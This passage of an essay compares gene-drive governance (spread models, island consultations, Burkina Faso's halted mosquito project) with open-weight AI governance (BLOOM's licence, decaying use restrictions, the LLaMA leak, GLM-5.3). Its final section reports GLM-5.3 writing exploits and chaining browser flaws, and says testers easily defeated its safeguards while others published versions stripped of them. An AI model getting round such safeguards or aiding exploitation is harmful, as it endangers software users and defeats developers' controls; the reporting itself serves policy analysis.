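An ordinary gene has c = 0 and stays at the same share. With c = 0.9, a drive that starts at 1% rises to 1.9%, 3.6%, 6.7%, 12%, 22%, 37% and, in the seventh generation, 58%. After ten generations it is above 99%, which takes less than a year for an insect whose generations last a month. A much less efficient drive, with c = 0.5, still passes 50% in eleven generations.

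The equation also shows why cleaning up after a release is hard. If a team cut the drive's share from 58% to 1%, the share would pass 50% again seven generations later.

The equation leaves out two obstacles that real drives face. Carrying the drive may make an animal less healthy or fertile. And the cell sometimes repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which usually changes the sequence so that CRISPR no longer recognizes it. Animals with the changed sequence are resistant to the drive, and their descendants may gradually replace its carriers. Some commentators concluded that drives would hardly spread in the wild, and a few implied that resistance could serve as a safeguard for experiments.

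Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with mathematical models in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*. A rare drive tends to increase if f(1 + c) > 1, where f is the fitness of its carriers compared with wild animals and c is the drive's efficiency at copying itself. Most drives that laboratories had reported by then had efficiencies between 0.37 and 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive can spread while making its carriers up to 27% less fit.

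This condition leaves out chance, which matters when only a few animals carry the drive. Noble and colleagues therefore also simulated releasing 15 engineered animals, with a fitness cost of 10%, into a population of 500. They tried efficiencies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.15, the last of which barely meets the condition. In all three cases, the drive and the resistant genes it created together changed most of the population on average. Resistance kept the drive from taking over completely but did not stop it from spreading. At an efficiency of 0.5, releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed an invasion. More than half of the population would have had to be resistant beforehand to keep the drive's average peak below 10%.

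They then divided the animals into five groups with occasional migration between them. With just one migrant every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to reach another group. A field trial on a seemingly isolated island may therefore not be contained. A report by the US National Academies had tentatively endorsed testing drives in stages that included such trials.

These results come from simulations and cover only drives that alter a species. A drive that suppresses a species by stopping it from reproducing might wipe out the local population, and itself, before spreading to another. Noble and colleagues still advise against developing suppression drives for local purposes until someone has modelled how far they would spread.

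### Drives that fade out

Noble and colleagues conclude that self-propagating drives are suitable only for projects meant to affect a whole species, such as malaria prevention. For other purposes, they recommend drives that stop spreading on their own.

One such design is the daisy-chain drive, which splits the machinery into several parts. Each part helps copy the next, but nothing copies the first, so it passes to only half of a carrier's offspring, like any ordinary gene. It becomes rarer if it reduces carriers' survival or reproduction. As it disappears, the second part stops spreading, and then the third. A crude model of this halves c in every generation. Starting from 1% with c = 0.9, the drive now levels off at about 4% instead of taking over. If the released animals made up 20% of the population, it would level off at about 56%. How far the gene spreads then depends mainly on how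 many animals people release, which a community can decide.

Other designs spread only once they make up a large enough share of a population, and die out below that threshold. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled such drives in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. A few migrants cannot establish the drive in a neighbouring population because they are too rare there. In principle, people could also undo a release by adding enough animals without the drive to push it below its threshold.

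Biologists have also proposed a reversal drive, a second drive that follows the first and cuts out its engineered cargo. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* explains that the CRISPR machinery would stay in the population's gene pool, so the second release would repair some of the damage without restoring the original animals. A developer who publishes a corrected version of an open-weight model also can't fully undo the first release, and the corrected version, unlike a reversal drive, doesn't change the earlier copies.

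### What the islanders chose

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to see what would happen if a community guided such a project from the start. He chose Lyme disease, which infects over 300,000 Americans a year. Ticks spread it to people, and many of the ticks pick it up from white-footed mice. Esvelt proposed giving the mice genes for protective antibodies, so that their descendants would be born immune and stop infecting ticks. The islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, off Massachusetts, have some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

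*Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes the meetings the project held before any experiments began. A workshop in December 2015 brought together ecologists, doctors, ethicists, regulators and people from the islands to ask whether the idea was worth presenting at all. In June 2016 the scientists spoke to about 30 people at a meeting of Nantucket's Board of Health. The next month they met the health agents of the six towns on Martha's Vineyard, and about a hundred residents and visitors in a library there.

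| Decision | What the scientists offered | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| What the mice should resist | Lyme disease, the ticks themselves, or both | Both, by a clear show of hands |
| Where the DNA should come from | White-footed mice only, or other species as well | White-footed mice only, by a smaller majority in conversations afterwards |
| How the genes should enter the population | A large release without a drive, or a smaller one with a daisy-chain drive | A large release, since the preference for native DNA ruled out the drive |

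The scientists told the islanders that they would not build a self-propagating drive under any circumstances, because it would probably spread to the mainland and every other population of the species. The community could choose only among designs whose effects would stay more or less on its own land.

Without a drive, the plan relies on releasing many engineered mice when wild ones are scarce. In spring, a field might hold only 100 wild mice, so the team could add 300 engineered ones without exceeding the 500 to 800 that normally live there in autumn. The immunity would fade over decades because it isn't expected to help the mice reproduce. If something went wrong, people could trap the mice and bring back wild ones, which would be laborious but possible on an island. The team planned to try the mice first on small, mostly uninhabited islands, compare those islands with one that received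 none, and have independent experts analyse the results.

Buchthal and colleagues argue that decisions like this should be made through civic governance rather than informed consent. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse, but nobody on an island can refuse to live among the new mice, so requiring everyone's agreement would in practice forbid any release. If each of 1,000 residents had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 23,000. The islanders already make collective decisions in town meetings, and the scientists tried to use existing institutions. According to *Driving towards ecotechnologies*, the two Boards of Health later appointed steering committees for the project, each with an outspoken sceptic among its members.

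The early meetings are weak evidence of consent. Thirty people are a tiny part of Nantucket's population, some of those in the library were visitors, and nobody took a formal vote. The scientists also chose the options and explained the science. They suspected that people disliked foreign DNA because they mistakenly believed that genes never move between distant species, so they asked who had eaten beef that month and said that a quarter of the cow's genome had come from snakes. They added that the decision belonged to the islanders, whatever their reasons. The preference for native DNA then ruled out a faster method, which suggests that the scientists meant it.

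The setting was also unusually favourable. Buchthal and colleagues point out that the islands have well-educated residents, a tradition of direct democracy and an unusual number of prominent scientists among their summer visitors. Even so, Sam Telford, a tick researcher on the team, had worked with the islanders on tick-borne disease for 20 to 30 years without persuading them to commit to any measure against it. By 2019 the project had isolated candidate antibodies, but nobody had yet made heritable edits in white-footed mice, and field trials were still to come. The islanders had influenced the design by then but had not yet had to decide on a release.

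### Burkina Faso's permits and the government's halt

Target Malaria, a research consortium with support from the Gates Foundation, wants to use gene drives to reduce the few mosquito species that carry most of the malaria in Africa. Delay does much more harm here, because malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* reports that one such drive wiped out captive populations in small cages in eight to twelve generations.

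In Burkina Faso the consortium moved in steps, beginning with mosquitoes that had no drive. A team at the country's Institute of Health Sciences Research joined in 2012 and spent years studying the local mosquitoes, preparing its insectary and informing the people concerned. On 1 July 2019 it released sterile genetically modified males, which could not pass on the modification. The team describes the release in *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The next step was a strain of males whose offspring are almost all male. They can reproduce, but without a drive they pass on the modification no more often than an ordinary gene.

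Before the second release, the team needed several approvals. Target Malaria (2025) lists a permit from the national biosafety agency on 11 July 2025, a favourable opinion from the environmental assessment agency four days later, approval from a health research ethics committee, and the agreement of the communities at the field sites. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 of the male-bias mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan.

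A week later the authorities ordered the team to suspend all its activities, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) also reports a raid. The ministry sealed the buildings that held modified mosquitoes and said it would destroy the remaining samples (APA News, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, 2025). A national coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticized the release. But the ministry's announcement gave no clear reason (Patinvoh, *Burkina*, 2025), so it is unclear whether the objection was to the science, the foreign partners or the way the team had sought consent.

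The project has not recovered in Burkina Faso. In Uganda, Target Malaria is still working with regulators and communities on strains without a gene drive but has no release planned, according to Think Global Health's 2026 commentary *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Scientists in Tanzania, working with Imperial College London, have developed laboratory mosquitoes with malaria-blocking traits that a drive could spread. Equatorial Guinea has begun working with the University of California Malaria Initiative and is considering gene drives for its malaria strategy. No one has released gene-drive mosquitoes anywhere in Africa.

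The same commentary recommends changing who runs the trials. A developer should supply the mosquitoes and the safety data but not also be the main sponsor, the public advocate and the judge of whether the product is ready. National authorities would approve each trial, and independent African-led groups would carry it out. This is close to Stern's demand for monitors who do not depend on the people they monitor.

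### Consent in international agreements

Indigenous peoples have long claimed a right to free, prior and informed consent over projects that affect their land. They must be able to decide without pressure, before the project starts, and with an honest account of what it involves. Unlike a patient's consent, this consent usually belongs to a people as a whole, who give or withhold it through their own institutions.

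The principle entered gene-drive policy through the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. In 2018 its members agreed that governments should consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only after assessing the risks case by case and taking measures against them. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, but only a duty to obtain consent gives a community a veto. The decision also leaves room for national law and circumstances, so in practice each government determines how much a refusal counts. In Yerevan in October 2026, the members adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan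 Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026)).

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organizations, voted on two competing motions. One called for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) reports that it failed by a single vote and describes the result as a betrayal of conservation's principles. The other motion set out a policy on synthetic biology. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025), which takes the opposite side of the debate, reports that 88% voted for it. The policy neither supports nor opposes the technology. It calls for case-by-case decisions and for the participation of affected communities, including free, prior and informed consent.

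IUCN (2025) calls the preparation of this policy its most inclusive consultation ever. It began with a citizens' assembly of representatives from 15 member organizations, who took a training course, deliberated for a week and produced 80 recommendations. Later drafts drew over 800 comments. The assembly was a sample of IUCN's membership, not of the public, and the policy doesn't bind governments. Careful preparation may have helped the policy win its large majority, but members remained almost evenly split on whether to release anything at all.

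### Whose consent counts

In 2016 New Zealand announced that it would eliminate its rats, stoats and possums by 2050. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warn that a self-propagating drive built for such a purpose could spread abroad by accident. Possums are an invasive pest in New Zealand but are native to Australia. Even if New Zealanders debated a possum drive thoroughly and approved it by a large majority, their vote would also decide the fate of Australian wildlife if the drive spread there.

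Mosquitoes can cross from Burkina Faso into its six neighbouring countries, so if one village agreed to the release of a self-propagating gene drive, a great many other communities should be asked too. A village that refused could still receive the drive from one that agreed, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse, where one party's decision to act overrides the restraint of the others.

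The case for asking communities is still stronger than this makes it look, because neither project asked anyone to approve a self-propagating drive. The researchers began with organisms whose effects would be small enough for people nearby to decide on. On the islands, they changed the technology to fit the community they could consult, which is easier than assembling everyone an unrestricted technology would affect.

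A community's power to veto a release depends on who is seeking its consent. Esvelt's team promised to respect a refusal on Nantucket, so the islanders' veto rested largely on the scientists' word. In Burkina Faso the villages agreed, but the state stopped the project anyway. Local consent was therefore not enough, and the effect of a local refusal remains untested. The government's veto worked because the insectary stood on its territory and the released mosquitoes carried no gene drive. If the team had released a self-propagating drive on 11 August, an order on 18 August would have closed the laboratory but might have come too late to stop the drive from spreading.

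### What carries over to AI

Gene-drive researchers have been able to hold back partly because there are few of them. A team that wants to release mosquitoes needs insectaries, years of fieldwork and permits from a host country. Target Malaria also depends on funders and governments instead of customers, so it loses less than a company would by moving slowly. This advantage may not last, since Noble and colleagues warn that a laboratory might even assemble a simple but invasive drive by accident. AI has this advantage only until a model is published, and even before then the few frontier developers compete for users and investors.

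Field trials also make gene-drive research visible long before it becomes dangerous. Villagers, campaigners and ministers could object to the mosquito releases of 2019 and 2025 while the drive itself was still in the laboratory. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's land or a neighbour's cooperation to release it, so outsiders may see nothing until it is published.

AI compares least favourably with gene drives on speed. Even an efficient drive takes generations to spread, which gives other countries time to notice it and perhaps prepare a response, whereas a model's weights can be on every continent the day they are released. Resistance and the poorer health of carriers also work against a drive. Copied weights don't weaken with age, although people may stop using them when better models appear.

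Biologists can also test a trait separately from the drive that would spread it, for example by releasing immune mice on an island and observing the effects before anyone considers adding a drive. AI developers can do something similar by hosting a model before they publish its weights. But there is no known way to limit published weights as a daisy-chain drive limits its own spread, such as by making copies stop working after a few months or outside one country. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training limits what each copy can do but doesn't stop copies from spreading.

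The timing of Mice Against Ticks is the easiest part for an AI developer to imitate. The islanders gave their views before the experiments began, when the scientists would have lost little if the answer had been different. A developer that asks the public only after it has paid for the training and promised customers the model weights will find it much harder to accept a no.

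## BLOOM, a shared model released with rules of use

BLOOM is a large language model whose makers tried to govern it as a commons. It was built in 2021 and 2022 on a French public supercomputer by BigScience, a research project that more than 1,200 people signed up for and that settled many questions by consensus. In July 2022 the project published the model's weights under a licence that forbids thirteen kinds of use and requires anyone who publishes a derivative model to pass on the same restrictions. Gene-drive researchers can so far only plan for what follows a release, but BLOOM has been public for over four years, and there is now evidence of how well such rules stay attached to copies of a model.

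### How BigScience made its choices

The BigScience project grew out of talks in late 2020 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing website, and the two French public bodies responsible for the Jean Zay supercomputer. Companies were training most large language models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) names only one non-corporate group outside China, EleutherAI, that had developed such models before BigScience. The founders obtained computing time to build a comparable model in the open and invited others to join.

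*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the members organized themselves. Ten proposed working groups grew to thirty, covering areas such as data, engineering, evaluation and law, and members could join several or start their own. Before acting on a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. The members also wrote an ethical charter. They debated its values in live meetings and shared documents, then adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the debate.

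Members had the most influence over the training data. They began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they then expanded Swahili to include other Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to include other Indic languages. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose its sources and guide its processing. Volunteers found 252 sources, many at events run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The final collection covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

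Having a say in the rules did not guarantee much data for a language. English made up about 30% of the text, while Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, had about 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. BLOOM translated very badly between Swahili and Yoruba. The volunteers also could not gather enough text by hand to make full use of the computer, so 38% of the text came from an existing crawl of the web. BigScience designed an international body to look after shared data long-term but did not manage to set it up before training began.

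Consensus is slow, and the project had computing time only for a fixed period. Akiki and colleagues admit that Hugging Face often resolved delays by assigning its own staff, and they doubt that the project would have achieved as much otherwise. They could trace contributions to the published work from only 365 of the people who had signed up. Only 24 members answered a survey at the end, and many of them wanted firmer direction and more money.

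### The eight principles before and after publication

| Design principle | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Members registered, and one grant covered one supercomputer. | Anyone may download, alter and republish the model. |
| 2. Rules that fit the place | Fluent speakers set the text filters for their own languages. | The same thirteen restrictions apply in every country and to every use. |
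| 3. Collective choice | Those affected by a decision could raise concerns and start new groups. | Users accept a finished text, although they can comment on it. |
| 4. Monitoring | All members could read the working documents. | BigScience can read the public pages of derivatives but cannot see private use. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | There was a code of conduct, but the project depended mainly on goodwill. | The licence has no scale of penalties for misuse. |
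| 6. Conflict resolution | Members discussed disputes in regular meetings. | There is a public comment page, and beyond that only the courts. |
| 7. Recognition | French public bodies supported the project, which had no legal status of its own. | Courts may not enforce the licence. |
| 8. Nested layers | Thirty groups ran their own affairs, and their chairs coordinated them. | Each developer should bind the next, but many do not restate the rules. |

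Before releasing BLOOM, BigScience did well on most of the principles. It was weakest on sanctions, but a volunteer project needs them less than an irrigation canal does, because a member who does nothing doesn't leave less for the others.

Collective choice had a more serious gap. BigScience existed to publish a model, so its members discussed how to release BLOOM but not whether to. The islanders of Nantucket could still refuse the engineered mice, whereas BigScience's one irreversible decision was already settled when people joined. This probably did little harm, because BLOOM performed about as well on English tests as OPT, a similarly sized model from Meta, and added little risk. A community that followed the same procedure with a much more capable model would have no vote on its most important decision.

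After the release, a project member posting as yjernite invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher who worked on hiding messages from censors inside ordinary-looking prose objected to the duty to label machine-written text, because a label would make the hiding impossible. Another project member promised to discuss the objection with the rest of BigScience. This was an easy and open way to raise a dispute. However, BigScience had granted its licence permanently, so it could relax a rule for everyone but not impose a stricter one on people who already had the model.

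### How the licence is meant to work

Under the licence from BigScience (2022), anyone may use, alter and share BLOOM free of charge if they respect its restrictions. Users may not, for example, exploit children, impersonate people, provide medical advice or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. The list reflects the worries of its time and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, though it forbids all illegal use.

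BigScience defined derivatives broadly to include both altered copies of BLOOM and new models trained on its outputs to perform similarly. A developer who shares a derivative, even only as a hosted model, must include the use restrictions in its own agreement with users and give them a copy of the licence. The developer may otherwise set its own terms, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*.

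Suppose a company trains BLOOM to give medical advice and publishes the derivative model, which a clinic then downloads and uses to advise patients. For the licence to stop the clinic, four conditions must be met.

The restrictions must first legally bind the clinic. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if the company left out the restrictions, the clinic may never have accepted them. Copyright would solve this problem because it binds everyone, including people who have never seen the licence. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that under American law weights probably have no copyright. People choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the weights' billions of values, and copyright does not protect purely functional works. Copyright does protect compiled computer programs,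 which are also just numbers, but Henderson and Lemley argue that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. They expected the question to stay open until a court decided a test case.

Somebody must then notice the breach. BigScience could find the company's derivative on a public website, but the clinic runs its copy on its own computers, and a patient who receives bad advice may not know which model produced it.

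Next, somebody must sue to enforce the licence. It is an agreement with "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a legal entity, so individual members would have to show that they hold rights in the model and find the money for a case. Large companies don't face these obstacles, yet Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court over its terms of use by the end of 2024. By then, many people had used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to make fake intimate pictures of real people, which its licence would almost certainly forbid. The lawsuit that followed came from the San Francisco City Attorney, who sued website operators under California law.

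Finally, a court would need an effective remedy. It could order the clinic to pay damages and stop using the model, and the company to take the derivative down, but it could not retrieve the copies that other people had already made. BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically, but it can do neither because it has no connection to downloaded copies.

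The chance of a penalty is the product of these four chances, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. With the invented values of 90% for a legal duty, 10% for detection, 20% for a lawsuit and 50% for an effective order, it comes to

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.009,

or slightly under 1%. Damages of $100,000 would then deter only someone who expected to gain less than $900 from the misuse. To deter a gain of $10,000, the damages would have to exceed $1.1 million.

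All four steps fail at once when a copy is anonymous. A person who gets the weights from a file-sharing network has not agreed to any rules, runs the model unobserved, and leaves no name or address for a lawsuit or court order.

The licence may still influence identifiable organizations that have a reputation to protect. Company lawyers often avoid breaching terms that a court might never enforce. Akiki and colleagues report that BigScience's lack of legal status made it harder for firms with powerful legal departments to join. A hospital group might likewise avoid using BLOOM for medical advice simply because the licence forbids it. Such caution helps prevent careless misuse by respectable users, but they are not the people most likely to cause serious harm.

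### How far the restrictions travel

A licence of this kind depends on every developer in a chain of derived models repeating the restrictions. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. In October 2025 the researchers collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face and extracted about 1.03 million links between a model and one derived from it. They used a program to search the licence texts for prohibitions on harmful uses. The program was right about 95% of the time on a sample of 200 licences that a person and an AI model had labelled. The researchers then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with such restrictions, following each chain for up to ten steps.

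The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. If *h* is the number of steps from the original, a curve with this half-life is

share = (1/2)^(h/1.31),

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and 7% after five. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and other families of models all lost restrictions along the way, though at different speeds.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often a reader of the public pages could tell whether restrictions applied. A reader could tell for 38% of models one step from the original, more than half at some of the next few steps, 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because from there on a reader cannot tell for at least 80% of models. The drop to 38% after one step matters more than this horizon, since most derivatives are close to the original.

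These figures describe public evidence. A restriction still applies if a developer forgets to mention it, and a missing notice does not prove misuse. The measure is also strict, because a model counts as undecidable if any ancestor's page does not state whether restrictions apply, even when the model's own page clearly states a restriction. A model can count as decidable even if its developer did not follow the rules. For example, a model offered without restrictions is decidable if it descends from one under a licence like BLOOM's, because a reader can see the contradiction.

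Restrictions disappear because the licence is separate from the model's weights. Someone who retrains BLOOM automatically keeps most of its abilities but has to copy the licence by hand. Merging models adds another difficulty because the parent models' licences may conflict. When only some of the parents were restricted, 6.6% of merged models carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all of them were. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

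For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied Python software packages, which list the other packages they need in machine-readable form. They scored each package's licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict. Starting from packages with a score of 1, the average fell to 0.53 one link away and 0.42 two links away, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three links. Licence strictness is not the same as a ban on harmful use, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that openness alone does not make rules disappear.

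They also simulated what would happen if a platform such as Hugging Face made developers fill in missing licences. One rule would give a model without a licence the strictest terms of its parents. The horizon did not move when the platform applied this rule to fewer than half of the unlicensed models, because many chains have no ancestor with a licence to inherit. Requiring every developer to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon from 7 steps to about 8.5 at 50% enforcement and about 20 at 75%. Some of this gain comes from the definition, since the simulation marks a model as restricted whenever its history is unknown, whatever the original developer wanted.

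Xu and colleagues would like the record of restrictions to stay attached to the model, for example through signed licence chains or information embedded in the weights, though they consider such tools immature. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines 500 of the descriptions that developers publish with their models and argues that these descriptions, use policies and licences have to work together. Either improvement would help an honest developer find out which rules apply, but someone who intends to break them can ignore the record or try to remove it.

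### LLaMA's leak

A developer can also try to keep the boundary closed by choosing who receives the weights. Meta did this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models that it offered to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People then copied them from one another over a file-sharing network, which had no central store for Meta to shut down. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to nearly anyone who accepted its terms.

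Most of the approved researchers presumably kept their promise, but limiting who has copies fails as soon as one person leaks theirs. If a developer gives the weights to 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Staged release is therefore much safer when the early groups use a hosted model than when they receive the weights.

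### What a community can still govern

Garrido-Merchán draws a more hopeful lesson from projects like BigScience. He counts model weights among the ingredients of AI that a community can hold in common, and compares each ingredient with Ostrom's eight principles. BLOOM's history supports the narrower claim that a community can govern how people make and maintain a model, but not the copies it has released.

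Several forms of commons governance work for data. In a data trust, a trustee manages people's data and has a legal duty to act in their interest. A data cooperative belongs to its members, as a credit union does. In federated learning, several organizations train one model together while each keeps its raw data on its own computers. A hospital that loses confidence in such a project can leave before the next round of training, but it cannot take back what the model has already learned from its patients' data.

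Computing power fits Ostrom's theory even better. Training BLOOM occupied 384 processors for about three and a half months, and nobody else could use them meanwhile. The operator of a shared supercomputer knows who is using it and can refuse access. It can also apply graduated sanctions by warning a team that breaks the rules, then cutting its hours, then excluding it. Garrido-Merchán's examples include the American National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which pool public computing capacity. Such a body could make independent safety tests a condition of its support, which would let it influence a model before anyone can copy it. But this works only on developers who need the shared machine, and the leading companies have their own.

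Evaluation is another candidate for commons governance. BigScience's members extended existing tests to more languages, and these tests remain useful for judging other people's models. However, they must be updated continually as models improve, and a company can use them without paying.

Switzerland has since built a model through more permanent institutions. The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on the public supercomputer Alps, with text in more than a thousand languages, and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if the owners objected after the text was collected.

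Apertus has established institutions and salaried researchers behind it, which BigScience lacked, but it gave outsiders less of a say. Its rules after publication are also weaker, because its licence, Apache 2.0, does not restrict harmful uses. When people ask for their personal information to be deleted, the developers cannot remove it from models already downloaded, so they offer a file that filters such information out of the model's answers and advise users to download an updated file every six months.

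### Concentrated power and the company's gift

The political case for open weights is that they stop a few companies from controlling a technology everyone may come to depend on. Le Scao and colleagues compare developers' choices with regulations because both shape people's lives, but developers make theirs without the consultation that normally comes before a regulation. Companies that host models also use their terms to protect their position. Henderson and Lemley list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among those that forbade customers to use their services, or the text those services generated, to build competing AI.

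The legal weakness of licences is partly welcome, because courts that enforced every condition a developer attached to its weights would enforce bans on competition along with bans on abuse. Henderson and Lemley are therefore ambivalent about this weakness, and would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds the security argument that closing access on its own moves the danger to places where it is harder to see and govern. It instead proposes controls on computer hardware, which physical inspection can verify. Because such controls could become a tool of censorship, several countries would have to agree before anyone activated them, public logs would record each use, and the powers would expire unless renewed. The argument is strongest where a comparable model is already available elsewhere. It is weaker for the first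 model with a seriously dangerous ability, because people denied access could not yet get that ability from another model.

The number of downloads also overstates how widely open weights spread power. Xu and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that about 55% of commercially available foundation models were open-weight in April 2025. But somebody who can run a model cannot necessarily build the next one. OpenUK, a British organization that promotes open technology, criticizes open weights as a gift that a company may not repeat. A permanent licence protects a user's existing copy but does not oblige the developer to publish a successor. Models become outdated quickly, so users who rely on such gifts stay independent only while the last one remains good enough.

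BigScience's organized work ended in May 2022, and although some members went on to related projects, no permanent body existed to train a second BLOOM. Apertus has better prospects of lasting because the institutions behind it will outlast any one model, but those institutions depend on public money that a government can cut. A community that wants a lasting alternative to the companies needs its own computing power and paid staff. It also has to decide whether a finished model is safe to publish, which BigScience never did.

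## GLM-5.3 and what stayed governable after publication

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, faced that decision in August 2026. Its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at hacking that the company delayed publishing the weights before eventually releasing them. Some people had warned that an open-weight model this good at hacking would cause a disaster, and others believe that nobody can govern a model once its weights are public. The months since the release provide some evidence on both claims.

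### From announcement to published weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It had trained the model on hacking exercises, but it writes in the model's Hugging Face description, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, so the whole improvement came from further training, and a rule that applied only to new base models would not have covered it.

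Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua University, Nankai University and the security firm Qi An Xin among those who tested the model. The tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in 269 major software projects. More than 1,000 were medium or high risk. The two-week delay was useful if the testers promptly told the software's makers, though it left little time to repair so many flaws.

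Z.ai also opened the hosted model to ordinary customers before it published the weights. SemiAnalysis lists the company's API and coding subscription among the first ways to use it. But on 18 August *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) still described a release limited to trusted partners, so it is uncertain when access widened. The two weeks ended on 28 August, and by 6 October the weights had been public for over a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which does not restrict harmful uses.

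Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and the early groups used a hosted model, so Z.ai could still have decided not to publish the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring depended on Z.ai hosting the model. The effects of the training remain in the published weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo them. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few companies controlling them.

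### What the assessments measured

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the American frontier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains how CAISI compared earlier models. It combined results from many tasks into one score, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves 20% of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 4) would solve 71% (odds of 10 to 4) with 400 more points. On such a scale, a model's lag is the time since the best American models had the same score.

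Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. One test, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, a model must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Even if every attempt were independent, chance would often produce a difference this small, so the test does not show that either model is better.

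Blanco reports that on 100 tasks drawn at random from an internal collection, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two somewhat older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, never did. Blanco also reports that Anthropic had a human expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic's testers easily defeated the model's safeguards, and other developers published versions without them within days.

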